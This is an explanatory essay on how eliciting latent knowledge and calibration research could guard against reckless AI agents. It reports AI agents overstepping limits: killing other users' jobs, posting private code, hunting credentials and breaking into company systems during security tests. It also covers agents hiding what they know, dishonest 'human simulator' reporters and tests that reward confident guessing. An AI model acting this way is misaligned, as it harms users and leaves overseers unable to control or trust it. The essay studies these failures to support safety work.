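# Eliciting latent knowledge and calibration as protections against reckless AI agents

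## How an AI agent can do serious harm without seeking power

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by running commands, editing files, sending messages or operating equipment, and chooses each step after looking at the result of the last. An agent with wide access can cause serious harm while only trying to complete its assigned task, if it exceeds limits it should have respected. Much of the writing about the worst outcomes, however, concerns agents that try to gain power over people.

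Research on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) and on calibration might prevent some of this harm. ELK research looks for ways to train a model to report what it believes, including about things its overseers cannot check. Calibration research tries to make a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. Both concern what an agent believes and what it tells people, so how much harm they can prevent depends on what the agent knew when it did the damage.

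### Reckless agents and power-seeking agents

Anthropic gives a working definition of recklessness in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that the company withheld from general release because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. (A system card is a developer's report on what a model can do and how safely it behaves.) Anthropic uses the word when a model seems to disregard explicit or common-sense safety limits on what it may do, and generally does not mean to imply anything about the model's internal reasoning.

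A reckless AI agent takes harmful actions in pursuit of an assigned task, ignoring stated or commonsense limits, with no aim of gaining power. In one case, a researcher asked an early version of an Anthropic model to end a single evaluation job on a server. The model ended every similar job that any user was running, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it posted an internal user's code on a public web page against the user's intent. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. After investigating, it was fairly confident that the model had been trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means, not pursuing an unrelated hidden goal.

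Recklessness is a different worry from power-seeking. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* summarises the usual argument that artificial agents with a wide variety of goals will have a motive to seek power, and will disempower humanity in seeking it. The argument rests on the idea that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) deliberately concentrated on power-seeking and set aside misalignment in the broader sense, which includes recklessness.

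Recklessness and power-seeking can overlap. Early versions of Claude Mythos Preview searched for credentials and tried to raise their own permissions, and access to things that the developer has locked away is a kind of power. A defender of the power-seeking argument could call this a small instance of the predicted behaviour. These episodes are better classed as reckless because the access served the task at hand, and Anthropic did not believe that any version it had tested would act coherently toward some other unwanted outcome. But an agent with narrow aims may still hide what it does. In fewer than 0.001% of interactions, early versions did something that they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to conceal it.

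Recklessness can become more dangerous without becoming more common. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model to that date, but also as probably the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. It compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. A more capable agent does more damage when it goes wrong, and its users find its methods harder to follow and have less reason to keep watching. Anthropic found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from alignment failures from "very low" to "low", citing its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

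### What the agent knew

Anthropic's definition leaves open whether a reckless agent is aware of the harm. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), groups the risks of advanced AI into four overlapping areas and uses awareness to distinguish two of them, misalignment and mistakes. Misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of its developer. A mistake occurs when a system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm the developer did not intend, without knowing that they would do so. In the paper's example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance, which burns out the line and causes a power cut.

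Under these definitions, an agent that knowingly burns out the line to finish its task is misaligned, even if it has no goal beyond the task.

Much then depends on what "know" means, and Shah and colleagues admit in a footnote that they rely on "a very expansive notion of what it means to know something". Their fuller definition depends on the reasons for the harmful output. A reason is intrinsic if the system could in principle predict it, so it must be present somewhere in the system or its training process. The model need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. A reason is extrinsic if it lies in the system's surroundings. If a system jokes about death without having been told that the user is at a funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the harm is a mistake.

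Shah and colleagues imagine a stock-trading system whose developers reward it for profit and penalise it when they catch it trading on inside information. Such training might produce a system that "honestly believes" its trades are legitimate. Under the broad definition, this system knowingly causes harm because the fault lies in its training, yet if an overseer asked whether its trades were legitimate, it would sincerely answer yes. The broad definition therefore works well for attributing a harm to the developer's training methods, but less well for deciding whether an honest report from the agent would have prevented the harm.

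Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses a rougher division. It describes a filter that blocks dangerous actions by the company's coding agent, and lists four reasons why an agent might take them. The agent may have been hijacked by planted instructions, or it may be pursuing a goal of its own. The other two reasons are closer to recklessness. In "overeager" behaviour, the agent understands the user's goal but goes beyond what the user would approve, for instance by using a credential it happened to find. In an honest mistake, it misjudges how far the effects will reach, for instance by taking a shared resource for a test copy. An overeager agent may or may not realise that the user would object, so we cannot tell from this division what the agent knew either.

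Criminal law draws these distinctions for people. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute for American legislatures, has influenced American criminal law most through its provisions on culpability (England, 2022, *Stated Culpability Requirements*). Section 2.02 defines four states of mind, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A person causes a result knowingly if they are aware that their conduct is practically certain to cause it. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", while a negligent person is unaware of such a risk but should have been aware of it. Both recklessness and negligence require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

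The legal sense of "reckless" is therefore narrower than Anthropic's. An agent that ignores an obvious safety limit is reckless in Anthropic's sense regardless of what it was aware of, but in law the same conduct could be knowing, reckless or negligent. The Code draws these distinctions to grade blame, which is not the point when the actor is software. The distinction between consciously disregarding a risk and failing to perceive it is still useful in practice, because an agent can report only a risk it has perceived.

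When an offence requires knowledge of a fact, the Code also treats awareness of a high probability that the fact exists as knowledge, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. Someone who sincerely held that belief on poor grounds would therefore lack knowledge, but could still be negligent.

A narrower sense of "know" than DeepMind's is more helpful for sorting cases. An agent knows of a harm if, when it acts, it holds the information that the harm is certain or nearly certain in a form that could guide its choice, whether or not it says so. A bias from training does not count as knowledge by itself. Here, "knows" and "believes" describe information in a system and imply nothing about consciousness.

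### Five ways to burn out a transmission line

Suppose a utility puts an AI agent in charge of routing electricity through a regional grid. One evening demand rises, and the operators tell the agent to keep a city supplied. Their standing instructions forbid it to load any line beyond what the line's condition allows. The maintenance log, which the agent can open, shows that one line is overdue for maintenance. The agent sends the full load through that line, which burns out, and the city loses power.

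In DeepMind's version, the agent may have lacked the information. Here the information is available to the agent, so it breaks a limit it could have respected. The agent takes the same action in all five of the following cases, which differ in what it believed and what it told the operators.

1. The agent knows of the harm and does not report it. It has read the log and worked out that the line will fail. Its message to the operators describes the new routing as normal, and if they asked about the line it would still not tell them.
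2. The agent has doubts and does not voice them. The log is hard to interpret, and the agent's internal estimate is something like a one-in-four chance of failure. Its message states flatly that the line can carry the load.
3. The agent is wrongly confident that the action is safe. It considers the line's condition, relies on an old inspection record, and concludes that failure is almost impossible. It tells the operators exactly that.
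4. The agent never considers the harm. It compares routes by cost and capacity, and the condition of the line does not enter into the comparison. It has no belief about the danger, hidden or otherwise.
5. The agent knows of the harm, says so or would say so if asked, and acts anyway. Its message might read that the line will probably burn out and that it is proceeding in order to meet demand. Or it might send no message, and answer correctly if someone asked.

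An agent that stays silent about a harm could fall under case 1 (knows and does not report) or case 5 (knows, is open about it and acts anyway), since it may leave out a fact simply because nobody asked. The difference is in what the agent would reveal if asked directly. In case 4 (never considers the harm), a direct question may lead the agent to form a new belief. For example, when asked whether the line is fit for the load, it may open the log for the first time. A good answer after the event is therefore weak evidence that the agent knew at the time.

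The cases also show why honesty and truth need separate words. An agent is honest if it reports what it believes, and truthful if what it reports is true. The agent in case 1 is dishonest. The agent in case 3 is honest, but its report is false because it is wrongly confident. In case 4, a message that mentions only cost and capacity may be both honest and true, but the operators still learn nothing about the danger.

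An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often its claims come true, so that claims made at 80% are right 80% of the time. Calibration has to be judged from a record of many claims. If the agent in case 3 said it was 99% sure, one burnt-out line would not show that it was badly calibrated, because a well-calibrated agent is still wrong on one such claim in a hundred. In case 2 (unvoiced doubts), the agent's internal estimate may be quite accurate, and the fault is that its message is more confident than that estimate.

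Researchers can look for white-box evidence that an agent held a belief it did not express. This evidence comes from the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, rather than from its words and actions. For example, when early versions of Claude Mythos Preview covered up rule violations, Anthropic found internal patterns associated with concealment and avoiding suspicion. Anthropic took these patterns as a sign that the models were aware they were being deceptive, even where their written reasoning left this unclear.

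### Which research reaches which case

The following table places each case under the DeepMind definitions and in criminal law, and gives the line of research that bears on it.

| Case | Under the definitions of Shah and colleagues | Nearest state of mind in law | Research that could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Knows and does not report | Misalignment | Knowledge | Eliciting latent knowledge |
| 2. Has doubts and does not voice them | Misalignment, if a doubt counts as knowledge | Recklessness | Both |
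| 3. Wrongly confident | Mistake, unless a bias from training explains the error | Negligence, if the error was gross | Calibration |
| 4. Never considers the harm | Mistake, unless a bias from training explains the omission | Negligence, if the omission was gross | Neither directly, though a question may prompt the thought |
| 5. Knows, is open about it and acts anyway | Misalignment | Knowledge | Neither, unless someone acts on the report |

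Case 5 is misalignment because the footnote by Shah and colleagues expressly includes harm that a model does not try to hide. Better reporting alone achieves least in this case, because the operators must also read the warning before the load changes and be able to stop the agent. The same requirements apply to cases 1 and 2 once research has revealed the hidden belief.

Cases 3 and 4 show the limits of elicitation. Shah and colleagues argue that overseers could rule out misalignment if they knew everything the system knew when it produced an output and always judged the output correctly. They add that this would not help with side effects the system itself was unaware of, such as the unexpectedly destructive properties of a new compound it had designed. Calibration could help in case 3 by lowering the agent's confidence enough for it to stop and ask, but in case 4 the agent has not assigned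 the danger a probability that calibration could correct.

Real incidents are harder to sort into these cases than invented ones. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access. It attributed this largely to operational failure, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. That explanation would make the incidents examples of case 3 (wrongly confident). Anthropic withdrew it that September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), acknowledging that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said it believed.

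Anthropic now distinguishes two faults in the incidents, recklessness and biased reasoning. Recklessness is a propensity to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm, and biased reasoning is a selective reading of evidence that favours justifying the model's actions. Anthropic called the judgement of one model, Claude Mythos 5, negligent as well as biased, because the model never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real after it reached the internet. White-box evidence weakly suggested that this model may have had doubts it did not express, which would move the incident toward case 2. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents.

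How much the two research programmes could help therefore depends on how the risk is divided among these cases, counting severity as well as frequency. If reckless agents usually know or suspect that they will cause harm but don't say so, methods that bring out hidden beliefs could prevent much of it. Both programmes are less promising if most of the harm comes from agents that never consider it, or that would freely admit it and go ahead.

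## The theory of getting a model to report what it knows

If overseers cannot check a fact themselves, they cannot tell a model's honest report about it from a plausible false one, so they cannot reliably reward the honest report. This problem's name and standard example come from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment.

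### The guarded diamond

The example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates it.

The system plans with a predictor, a model that uses the camera's footage so far to forecast what the camera will show if the system takes a given sequence of actions. People rate forecast videos by how good the outcome looks, and another model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast video would get a high rating. The plans it finds may be far too complicated for the owner to follow.

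The ratings depend on what the camera shows. A plan that keeps the diamond safe gets a high rating, but so does one that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera to keep it showing a diamond after a theft. Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible for the owner to install more cameras, but they expect that a sufficiently sophisticated system could get round those too, and they would rather not have people in a permanent contest with their own security system.

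"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes asking the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, instead of relying on the footage it predicts. After someone tampers with the camera, the footage no longer depends on what is happening in the room. The predictor can forecast that footage correctly only if its calculations somehow account for the tampering, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering. If it correctly answers that the diamond is gone, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the trick works.

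Developers add a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. Nobody knows the right answers in the hardest cases, so developers train the reporter on easier ones. They let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can follow every plan and any tampering is obvious, and train the reporter on questions that people can answer with confidence. They hope it will keep answering correctly when the questions become too hard for people.

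### Two reporters with the same score

To show how this hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of variables, with arrows showing which depend on which, and probabilities that let a reasoner infer some variables from others. The two networks can have different variables. A person might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag", while the predictor might record what is at each point in space.

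One possible reporter is a direct translator, which finds the diamond among the predictor's points in space and reports its location in human terms. Another is a human simulator, which uses only the footage, the actions and the forecast video to predict what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. The table shows how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

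| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera and takes it | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training questions cover only situations that people can judge correctly, like those in the top two rows. Both reporters give the same answers in these situations, so their scores don't favor the direct translator. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling errors aside, because they see several promising ways to reduce them and because the two reporters tie even when every label is correct.

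"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" does not claim that training would produce the human simulator. It says translation could plausibly be the natural solution, since the predictor has already worked out what is going on. But it looks for a method that works in the worst case, because one that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning. It therefore treats the research as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where that method would produce a bad reporter. A single coherent counterexample is enough to reject the method, even if the situation is unlikely to arise.

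### Proposed fixes and their counterexamples

An obvious first step is to improve the training data by having a person operate the vault while trying to fool other people, then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets the question wrong, while a direct translator gets it right. The breaker then proposes a more thorough human simulator, which still reasons in human terms but checks for all hundred flaws. This simulator matches the operator's labels but would miss an attack that relied on physics no human understands.

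Since data alone may not separate the reporters, developers could add a penalty for some feature of the bad one. Training would then minimise a sum:

total loss = loss on the answers + λ × penalty

Here λ is the weight on the penalty. If both reporters answer the training questions equally well, training favors the one with the lower penalty.

One way to favor a direct translator over a human simulator might be to penalize complexity. A human simulator needs a whole model of how people understand the world, while a direct translator only needs to map the predictor's concepts to human ones. The mapping seems simpler, but it may grow as the predictor becomes larger and less like a human mind, and the model of people does not, so the penalty could end up favoring the simulator.

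Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. In their example, the predictor tracks every cell, while people see only the number of live cells in large blocks and think in terms of objects that move or flicker. The direct translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, and the length of that description grows in proportion to the number of cells. The description of the human rules for how objects behave grows more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the direct translator is more complex than the human simulator, so the penalty favours the simulator.

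A penalty on computation time looks more promising. To answer a question, a human simulator must reason through a person's picture of the world, while a direct translator can look the answer up, reusing work that the predictor has already done. But if the predictor has, for example, ten trillion variables, looking up an answer may mean consulting many of them. If the training questions require only fairly easy human reasoning, the simulator again has the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, because training questions that demanded hard enough reasoning might give the direct translator a lasting advantage. They left designing such a set of questions as an open problem.

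*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising a reporter for relying on the late stages of the predictor's calculation. The predictor may work out that a robber takes the diamond before it works out what the camera will show, so an honest reporter could stop early. The counterexample is a robber who rigs the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera is rigged, it can predict that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, before it works out whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers with what the owner will believe can therefore stop sooner than an honest one, so the penalty favours it, even though it will report that the diamond is safe whether or not it is stolen.

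In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* describes 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, but no method without a counterexample. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the footage stays the same. A human simulator could earn this reward dishonestly by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that fit the footage.

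Each of these counterexamples shows only that a fix could fail under some conditions, so they are weaker evidence than they may appear. In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50% chance that there is a solution that works even in the worst case.

### The impossibility theorem

The 2021 report argued against one proposal at a time, while *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved a result about a whole class of training methods. The paper uses causal influence diagrams, which show variables and the causal arrows between them. Some variables are marked as an agent's decisions and others as utilities, the scores that the agent's training rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent has that information when it decides. Such variables are observable to the agent, and all others are latent.

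Their main example is an AI weather reporter that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine is latent because no instrument measures it, but the agent can make a good guess because sunshine affects the other measurements. The developers see the same measurements, so they can check an answer about the recorded temperature directly. They can only compare an answer about sunshine with their own best guess, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the agent's score.

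To define honesty, Friedl and colleagues separate the true model of the environment from the agent's own model of it. Suppose someone asks the agent about a variable Y. The answer y is honest if, for every other possible value ŷ,

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes),

where P is the probability according to the agent's own model. In words, an honest answer is the agent's best guess, even if that guess is wrong. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a football referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and so honestly overrules their correct call.

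Errors in the feedback can make dishonesty score higher than honesty. Suppose the weather developers always label hot days as sunny. On a hot, wet day, the agent may think cloud is more likely, but they reward it for answering "sunny". Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make mistakes an agent can learn to predict, every agent that scores as well as possible will be dishonest. Random mistakes need not have this effect.

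The impossibility theorem covers the more favourable case, where evaluators make no mistakes during training. The proof compares two goals an agent might have: giving the answer that is most likely to be true, and giving the answer that the evaluator will judge to be true. Both goals lead to the same answers in every training situation, so an agent with either goal gets a perfect score. Outside training, there is some situation in which the evaluator would be wrong, and an agent that aims to match the evaluator will be dishonest there. A training method that selects agents only by their scores may produce this agent.

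Friedl and colleagues conclude that feedback-based training that depends only on the agent's behaviour cannot guarantee an honest agent, even if the feedback in training is perfect. The result also covers systems that only answer questions, such as the proposed "Scientist AI".

The proof is short and relies mostly on the assumption of indifference. Still, the theorem shows that the problem does not depend on the mismatch of concepts that occupied Christiano and colleagues. Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so no translation is needed, yet honesty and imitation of the evaluator still score equally.

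### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a dishonest agent is possible, but not how likely one is. A training method that produced an honest agent in 99 runs out of 100 would be consistent with it. Such a method could prevent a great deal of harm, although developers would still want a way to detect the dishonest agent. Researchers need experiments to find out how often elicitation works on real models.

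Indifference may also fail in practice. The process that adjusts a network's parameters may tend towards one kind of solution, so two agents with equal scores are not necessarily equally likely to come out of training. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent if, for all the developers know, it could produce either agent, so the assumption could stop holding if developers learned more about what training tends to produce. The penalties on complexity and computation time are meant to favour one agent over the other, and they might work on ordinary models even though they fail in the worst case. As a practical measure, Christiano and colleagues suggest training many reporters with different penalties and data, and treating a plan as suspect if any of them reports tampering. This would work as long as at least one reporter detected the tampering and reported it.

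Researchers have continued to look for training methods since the theorem appeared. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of oversight during training and conditioning the model on that quality. After training, developers would ask for the behaviour that suits an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had discussed a related idea among the prize entries, in which developers label each training judgement with its evaluator's level. It objected that a model might learn what produces the judgements at each level in the training data, and then behave badly when asked for a level absent from that data.

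The theorem does not cover methods that examine a model's internals, because they do not depend on behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues name feedback from such methods as a direction for future work. In a simple case, researchers might find a single neuron that is active when the diamond is in the room, and read the answer from it without asking the model. But the neuron might instead be active when a person would think the diamond is in the room, and the two kinds of neuron would behave alike on every example that people can check.

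Christiano and colleagues think researchers could distinguish such neurons in simple cases by studying how each relates to the rest of the network. They expect this to be much harder if a human concept corresponds to a very complicated combination of internal signals, because many combinations could then seem to fit, and researchers would need a principled way to choose among them. White-box evidence thus gives researchers more information, but they still have to decide which interpretation is right.

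### What a perfect reporter could tell the grid's operators

Suppose someone solves all this, and the agent running the regional power grid has a perfect direct translator attached. Its operators can ask any question and learn what the agent actually believes. How much this helps depends on which of the five cases they face.

In case 1, the agent knows that the overdue line will burn out and does not report it. This is the diamond problem in another setting. If the operators ask the reporter before the load changes whether the line will survive the evening, it answers no, and they can stop the change.

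In case 2, the agent privately puts the chance of failure at one in four. This doubt is itself a belief, so a reporter can reveal it, but the operators need to ask how likely the line is to fail. If they ask "Will the line hold?", the honest answer by Friedl and colleagues' definition is "yes", because that is the agent's best guess, and the operators get no warning. Friedl and colleagues note that a question can ask for a probability, and that honesty would then need a different definition.

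Christiano and colleagues have the reporter answer with probabilities in their Game of Life example, but they point out that such answers are harder to grade. If the diamond stays in the room, a reporter that gave this a 10% chance is not unambiguously wrong compared with one that gave it 90%. As with calibration, a single outcome is little evidence of how good the probabilities were.

Even a perfect reporter cannot correct the agent's error in Case 3, because it reports only what the agent believes. The agent has relied on an old inspection record and puts the chance that the line will fail at one in a thousand. When the operators ask how likely a failure is, the reporter gives that figure, so they let the agent proceed and the line burns out. The operators might have caught the error if they had thought to ask which inspection record the agent used. Christiano and colleagues accept the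 same limit in the diamond example, where the direct translator will also answer wrongly if a trick fools the predictor as well as the people.

More capable agents should make fewer such errors. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, an agent's honest answers are all true once it is capable enough and has enough information. The information condition is hard to meet because the agent's observations must settle the answer with certainty, and a maintenance log rarely settles whether a neglected line will fail on a particular evening. The proof also assumes that the agent's decisions affect nothing in the environment except its own score, which may be true of a weather reporter but not of an agent that switches power lines.

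In case 4, the agent never considers the line's condition, so there may be nothing for the reporter to translate. In the diamond example, the SmartVault's predictor had to keep track of tampering because tampering changes the video it was trained to forecast. By contrast, a routing agent rewarded in training only for keeping cities supplied might never have needed to keep track of worn lines, especially if lines seldom failed in training. Christiano and colleagues do not define knowledge formally, but the signs they give include that the fact matters to the model's training objective and that some feature of the model's calculations tracks the fact. An agent trained to ignore side effects could lack both. There is therefore less reason to expect latent knowledge of harm that falls outside the agent's task than of harm that affects what it was trained to predict or achieve.

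The agent in case 5 would admit the danger to anyone who asked, so a perfect reporter would add only the assurance that the admission is sincere.

### Whether a reckless agent has anything to hide

Someone might object that these methods suit AIs that seek power, which have a reason to mislead their overseers, rather than reckless ones. A reckless agent is only trying to finish its task, so perhaps its operators can simply ask it what it is doing and believe the answer.

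A human simulator can give false answers without any motive to deceive. In the diamond example, the reporter answers falsely because it was rewarded for answers that people judge correct, not because the predictor wants the diamond gone. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains for general readers that if the training answers contain no mistakes, training does not favor true answers over what the questioner thinks is true. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a more general version of the problem, that the mathematical objectives used in training often capture only part of what developers intend.

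The same could happen on the grid. Suppose developers trained the agent to write status messages and rewarded the messages that operators judged accurate. When their screens showed normal readings, the operators approved messages that described the routing as normal. The agent may have learned to write whatever an operator looking at those screens would accept. If so, on the evening when the line is about to fail but the screens still look normal, the agent will report that the routing is normal and leave out what it knows, even if it isn't trying to keep anything secret.

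The objection is still partly right. A human simulator gives a wrong answer only where the people it imitates would be wrong. Many reckless acts, such as deleting a shared file or overloading a line that the log lists as overdue for maintenance, are easy for people to understand once they look. Developers can stage such acts in training, show the evaluators the log as well as the screens, and reward the agent for reporting the danger. A direct translator and a human simulator would then both warn of the danger. This remedy becomes less reliable as agents carry out plans that people cannot follow even with all the records.

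## The theory of calibrated confidence and rare, severe harm

A perfect reporter could show the grid's operators that the agent assigns the worn line a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. The operators would still need to know whether that estimate is reliable, and calibration is one way to check. But when harms are rare and severe, an agent can be almost perfectly calibrated and still make disastrous decisions.

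### Measuring calibration

Let Y be 1 if an action causes harm and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability of harm that the agent states beforehand. The agent is calibrated if, for every value of p that it uses,

P(Y = 1 | the agent states p) = p.

So among all the actions to which it gives a 20% chance of harm, 20% cause harm.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table of 123 rain forecasts published in 1920. Fifteen of them gave a 40% to 49% chance of rain. It rained after 8 of those 15 (53%), so these forecasts were somewhat too low.

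Expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps over all the forecasts. Analysts sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compute

ECE = sum over bins of (share of forecasts in the bin) × |observed frequency − average forecast|.

If the fifteen rain forecasts averaged 45%, the gap in their bin is about 0.08. The bin holds 12% of the forecasts, so it adds about 0.01 to the expected calibration error (ECE). A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an ECE of 0.

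The Brier score works on single forecasts and needs no bins. It is the average of (p − Y)², and lower is better. If the true chance of harm is q, the expected score for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the forecast, and the term before it is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the chance is q therefore expects the best score from stating q. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper, a definition that *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) traces to work by Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

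Some natural-looking scores are not proper, such as the absolute difference between p and Y. Under this score, a forecaster who believes the chance of harm is 27% would expect an error of 0.39 from stating 27%, but only 0.27 from stating zero. An agent trained on it would learn to report zero risk whenever it thought the chance of harm was below 50%.

### Calibrated but useless

Suppose that 27 of every 100 actions an agent proposes would cause harm. A forecaster that gives every action a 27% chance of harm is perfectly calibrated, since its forecasts match how often harm occurs. But the forecasts don't help operators decide which actions to stop, because every action gets the same forecast.

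This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to harmful actions than to harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means every harmful action ranks above every harmless one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

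A second forecaster gives 50 of the actions a 50% chance of harm and the other 50 a 4% chance. If 25 actions in the riskier group and 2 in the safer group turn out to be harmful, this forecaster is also perfectly calibrated.

| | Always 27% | Either 50% or 4% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.197 | 0.144 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| Harmful actions found by checking the 50 with the highest forecasts | 13 or 14 on average | 25 |

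The Brier score distinguishes the two forecasters, although ECE does not. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) explains this by writing the score as the sum of a calibration term and a refinement term. The calibration term is zero for both forecasters, while the refinement term shrinks as the observed frequencies in the groups move towards 0 or 1.

Developers can often repair calibration after training by fitting a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies. This does little for discrimination, because a curve that always rises leaves the forecasts in the same order. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI models estimate the chance that finished code patches were correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, such a curve cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, so the adjusted probabilities closely matched observed frequencies. But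 the model's AUROC was only 0.58, which means its forecasts still barely distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones.

### Why training rewards guessing

Developers first train a language model to predict text, scoring it on the logarithm of the probability it gave to each word that came next. This is a proper score, so it pushes the model towards calibrated probabilities. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reprint OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage and less so after reinforcement learning.

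Even a calibrated model of this kind will state falsehoods. If it doesn't know when someone was born, it may spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which accurately reflects its ignorance. But when it writes a sentence it has to pick one date, and the sentence doesn't show that the other 364 were equally likely. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that the rate of such errors is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

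Later training could teach the model to write "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Each can answer 60 correctly, and its best guess on each of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. On those 40, one model guesses and the other writes "I don't know". The table gives their expected scores when the penalty for a wrong answer is zero, one or three points.

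| Cost of a wrong answer | Model that guesses | Model that admits ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 3 | −20 | 60 |

Under ordinary grading, the guesser scores ten points higher despite making 30 false statements. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software and passes only repairs that satisfy a set of automatic checks. A coding agent that stops to report a doubt scores zero, the same as one that submits a broken repair. If developers select or train agents on such scores, they favour agents that continue despite doubts.

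The effect also influences which safety methods developers choose. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested a simple way to reduce errors on 4,326 factual questions. The model answers each question twice and withholds its answer if the two disagree. Gemini 3 Pro made fewer errors this way, but its accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected the method. When each error was penalized by one point, the method raised the model's score from 0.43 to 0.52.

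One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points and no answer scores 0, a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Four leading models withheld more answers when told the penalty, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so a model that never answered would have scored higher.

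Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold in real requests. Agents are rarely given one either, and nobody tells the grid agent how much harm a burnt-out line would do. The penalties in these tests are also tiny compared with severe harm. A penalty of 10,000 would require 99.99% confidence.

### Small errors about severe harm

Suppose an action brings a benefit of 1 and, if it goes wrong, a harm of 10,000 in the same units. If p is the probability of harm, the expected gain from acting is

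1 − 10,000p,

which is positive only if p is below 1 in 10,000.

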